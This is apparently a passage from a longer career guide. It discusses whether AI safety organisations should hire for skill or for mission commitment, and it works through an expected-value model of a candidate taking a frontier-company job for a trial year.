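AI safety organisations disagree about whether to hire good specialists who don't share their outlook. Some hiring managers put commitment to the mission first because they think a committed person can learn the job, whereas an uncommitted one will make bad decisions that are hard to correct. Others put professional skill first. They argue that anyone who applies to a small organisation in an obscure field at a modest salary has already shown some commitment, and that testing for more drives away good people.

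One compromise is to expect more knowledge of AI safety in some jobs than in others. On this view, accountants, lawyers and personnel managers can do well without knowing much about the field, but programme managers and grantmakers need to understand its debates, because much of their work is noticing opportunities that an outsider would miss. Critics of hiring outsiders add that an organisation may never be able to promote a specialist who doesn't grasp its strategy, which is awkward for both. The mismatch begins to matter if the organisation does promote her, or if another hires her for a job with more discretion.

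Some anecdotal evidence supports hiring outsiders. One organisation hired a senior professional with no AI safety background to deal with outside institutions, and reported a large benefit after a few weeks of learning. Another let people with no operations background run its operations, then had to correct their work and train them. Sceptics doubt that anyone can learn the field's arguments in weeks without a lot of individual teaching, because it is easy to memorise a few sentences about each school of thought and believe that you understand it. Nobody has compared the two kinds of recruit systematically, and the reports come from a few people, mostly at organisations that train newcomers or work on governance.

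Part of the dispute arises because a hiring manager who asks for "alignment" with the mission may want someone who cares about the risks from AI, someone who knows the field's vocabulary, or someone who agrees with the organisation's strategy. A nurse who worries about AI may not know the vocabulary or agree with the strategy, while a well-read student may know the vocabulary and care very little about the risks. Managers can mistake unfamiliarity with the field for indifference. They also recruit heavily through personal contacts, which favours people who already talk as they do. For operations jobs, many organisations rely on work tests, which show what an applicant can do without requiring anyone to guess her beliefs, but can't show how she would use authority unsupervised.

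The employer and the candidate need agreement for different reasons. An employer assumes that its strategy is right, so it worries about agreement mainly in jobs that require the employee to use her own judgement. A candidate also has to consider whether the strategy is wrong. An accountant at a frontier company, for example, can do her job well without believing in the company's plan. But her work helps the company operate, so if she thinks it makes a catastrophe more likely, that is relevant to her decision even if the employer doesn't ask about her views.

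She should still find out how much agreement the employer expects. If she conceals a serious disagreement to get the job, dissenting will be harder from her first day, and she may discover too late that nobody with her views gets promoted. She could ask the hiring manager what people on the team disagree with in the strategy. If the manager can't think of any disagreements, either the team is unusually united or people don't feel free to mention them.

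### Trying a job for a year

A candidate can take a job partly to find out whether the organisation's strategy is right and how well the work suits her. This is better than making a final decision now if she is likely to learn something that would change her mind, and if she would act on it.

Take the harmful version of offer 2 again, and treat the values as yearly amounts over five years. Accepting offer 1 for the whole period gives 5 × 6.44, or 32.2. Suppose instead that she works at the frontier company for a year, finds out for certain whether its strategy is right, and can still move to the nonprofit. The first year is worth 0.44. If the company turns out to be right, which she thinks has a 40% chance, she stays and each later year is worth 1.2 × 15 − 1, or 17. Otherwise she moves and each later year is worth 6.44. The expected total is

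$$0.44 + 4 \times (0.4 \times 17 + 0.6 \times 6.44) \approx 43.1.$$

The job itself looked like the worse offer. Trying it is still much better than refusing it, but only because the employee can leave.

A year is seldom enough to settle the questions on which strategies differ, and the evidence someone gets in that year may only sometimes point to the right answer.

| How often the evidence is right | Expected total if she tries the job first |
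| --- | --- |
| 100% | 43.1 |
| 90% | 37.3 |
| 80% | 31.5 |
| 70% | 26.2 |

If the evidence is right 80% of the time, the trial is slightly worse than taking offer 1 straight away. At 70%, even good news would raise $q$ only to about 61%, just short of the 62% she needs, so she would move to the nonprofit whatever she learned. Before she accepts, she should therefore name something she could see within a year that would change her mind. That might be whether managers delay a model when her team's tests fail, but probably not whether alignment is solvable.

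The calculation also assumes that she leaves when she should. Suppose the evidence is perfect but there is only a probability $\ell$ that she goes after learning that the company is wrong. Staying would then do her cause 10.6 units of damage a year, counting the cost of dissent. Her expected total becomes

$$2.2 + 40.9\,\ell,$$

which exceeds 32.2 only if $\ell$ is above about 73%. Someone whose shares arrive over four years, whose visa depends on the employer or whose friends will all be colleagues may not have a 73% chance of leaving. Even less would be enough to spoil the trial if the company also changes how she interprets the evidence. And the nonprofit may have filled its vacancy by then, which would lower the value of leaving.

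She will learn much more about fit from a year in the job. After twelve months she will know whether she is good at the work and can tolerate her manager, and she can judge both without a view on the future of AI. If her disagreement is partial, taking the job is a reasonable way to find out, because her work will do some good even if the year is disappointing. If it is foundational, her work may do harm during that year, so she would do better to test her fit first on a short project or in a similar job at an organisation she trusts more.
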